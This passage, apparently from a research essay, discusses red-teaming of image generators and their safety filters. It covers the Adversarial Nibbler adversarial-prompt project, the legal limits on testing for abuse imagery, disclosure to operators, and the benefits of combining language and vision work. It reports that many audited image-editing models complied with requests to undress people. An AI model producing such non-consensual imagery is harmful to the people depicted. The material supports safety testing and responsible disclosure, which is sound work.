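Adversarial Nibbler is the best existing example of how such a project could work. Its team included people from Google, MLCommons, the AI company Cohere and universities in the United States, Britain and Switzerland. They ran it on Dynabench, a platform that already hosted language tests such as question answering and machine translation.

The project sensibly had volunteers look for implicitly adversarial prompts and explain the harm, and had professional raters with safety training judge the submitted prompt-image pairs. Dynabench projects normally have volunteers check each other's work, but the organisers didn't ask them to check each other's disturbing pictures.

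Quaye and colleagues checked the raters by mixing in examples with expected answers. The raters matched those answers 92% of the time for pictures and 82% for prompts. One rater did worse on the prompts, but the team kept that person's labels because the rater had often answered "unsure" and seemed to be working carefully. The team was right to keep them, since removing careful raters who disagree would make the data look more certain than it is.

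To recruit participants, the organisers held six hackathons, advertised on the data-science platform Kaggle, and offered a leaderboard and the chance to publish at the ART of Safety workshop. Even so, they estimated from web traffic that more than 70% of first-round participants were in North America or Europe and almost none were in Africa.

The second round, from October 2023 to January 2024, therefore concentrated on Sub-Saharan Africa. Aroyo and Smith-Loud describe online sessions, office hours, and events in Ghana and Nigeria. Of the 111 participants, 83 came from 14 countries in the region. Only 127 of the 3,716 prompts used African languages, so the project broadened participation much more than language coverage.

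The team released the prompts and pictures with their safety labels, along with the code and a tool for exploring the data. It published only a combined verdict of safe or unsafe from its closed-source classifiers, not their individual results. Other researchers can therefore see where the classifiers as a group disagreed with people, but not which classifier needs fixing.

Quaye and colleagues chose not to publish results for each generator, partly to avoid advertising weaknesses to malicious users. The companies behind the generators could also change their models, filters and prompt rewriting during the competition, so a ranking would have been unreliable. The dataset can't measure imbalances across many pictures, because participants submitted individual examples.

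Human review would be the main obstacle to building a larger dataset. Raters spent an average of just over five minutes on each pair. With five raters for each of the 1,518 pairs, that comes to more than 630 hours. A dataset a hundred times larger would require over 63,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work. A larger project could send only disputed or unfamiliar cases to five people, but it would also need to check a random sample of the rest to find harms that nobody had thought to dispute.

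Nibbler's first paper used its prompt-image pairs to examine existing classifiers. A joint programme would need to go further, using the pairs to train a new safeguard and then running another round of attacks against it.

### Pictures that testers may not create

Researchers usually test a generator by asking for forbidden content and inspecting the result. For child sexual abuse imagery, a test that produces such an image could itself be a crime. A team can test the prompt check alone by stopping the system before it generates anything, but this leaves the generator and the image check untested.

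The problem is worse when a tester must show that violations are rare, because this takes many attempts and no one can guarantee in advance that every picture will be lawful. If a tester sees no violation in *n* independent attempts, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a violation.

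In November 2025 the UK government proposed changing the law to let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF, check whether models can produce abuse imagery. This is better than a general exemption for anyone who claims to be doing research. Most university groups would probably still depend on an authorised partner. The university groups could design the prompts and the statistics, while the partner ran the test and returned only counts.

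An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. The ban will give operators a stronger reason to show that their safeguards work, but it doesn't by itself give outside researchers a lawful way to check. Before testing, a European team would need legal advice on which images it may generate, store or share.

Volunteers could agree to the use of their photographs in tests of adult intimate imagery, where the law allows it. Such tests would measure whether the system edits the picture, but not whether it recognises that a person hasn't consented. Recognising a lack of consent requires information that isn't in the picture, such as a record of who uploaded it and what permission the person shown has given.

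Researchers also have to decide what to release. *InGuard* comes with the prompts and risk labels from its benchmark but not the source images or the unsafe pictures. Withholding these images protects people from harmful material, but it also prevents other teams from checking whether the judge labelled the original pictures correctly. They would have to generate new ones, which may differ. A reasonable compromise would be to give vetted reviewers supervised access to a sample of lawful pictures.

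### Access and disclosure

Outsiders who test a commercial product usually see only a picture or a refusal. Suppose a system stops 950 of 1,000 forbidden requests. The prompt check may have stopped all 950, or it may have stopped 500 and left 450 to the image check. Without the operator's logs, researchers can't tell which happened, whether the two checks miss the same requests, or whether a repair improved the intended component.

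An operator could give vetted testers the result of each check without revealing the model's weights or the users' data. It would also need to say when it changed the model, the filters or the instructions for rewriting prompts. Some of this information would help attackers, so the operator could withhold thresholds from the public report and release them only under supervision.

*Keep It CALM* acknowledges that analysing a safeguard's limits can help attackers adapt. Testers should therefore send working prompts to the operator first and publish a general description of the weakness after a fixed period. The deadline matters because a company may ignore the report or fix the weakness only partly, as OpenAI did after Mindgard's report.

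Private disclosure is less useful for downloadable models, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. Researchers can still notify platforms that run those models, so the platforms can add checks to their services. Researchers should publish less detail when no fix is possible, even though this makes the result harder to reproduce.

### Is the division between fields the real obstacle?

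One objection is that multimodal models are already ending the division between language and vision research. OpenAI's moderation service accepts text and images, and its monitor considers both. A developer can now give a vision-language model the prompt, the image and the policy without needing researchers from the two fields to work together first.

A single model can now accept both text and images, which is a good reason not to build a new institution merely to connect text classifiers with image classifiers. But such a model can still misread a local insult or fail to connect a sign with the scene around it, and a single score can hide the reason for the error. White Circle's calibration tests also show that capable models can assess generated pictures poorly. The case for joint research is now strongest for designing tests and labels, and weakest for the basic engineering of a model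 that accepts both inputs.

A more damaging objection is that many failures come from incentives. Most of the image-editing models that AI Forensics audited complied with a plain request to undress someone. Existing filters could have blocked many such requests, but the developers or the platform had to use them, and further research on subtle wording would not have changed that.

Commercial incentives also affect the evidence, because neither operators nor companies that sell AI security have much reason to fund a neutral test that could embarrass them. For hosted products, giving independent testers access would probably help more at first than another academic benchmark, since several of the experiments above depend on information that only operators have.

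The phrase "language and vision" may also be too narrow. Security researchers know how to model an attacker who adapts, social scientists know how to sample populations and interpret disagreement, and lawyers have to determine which tests are permitted. In Nibbler, people recognised local harms that more computing power or a better image encoder could not have identified.

Researchers should choose a project's members according to the failure they want to study. Work on text encoders could begin with a small group of language and vision researchers, because Stable Diffusion is open and the measurements are mostly technical. A project on insults in Nigerian Pidgin should begin with speakers who know how people use them. Testing a commercial product for illegal imagery requires an authorised organisation and the operator's cooperation before technical work can start.
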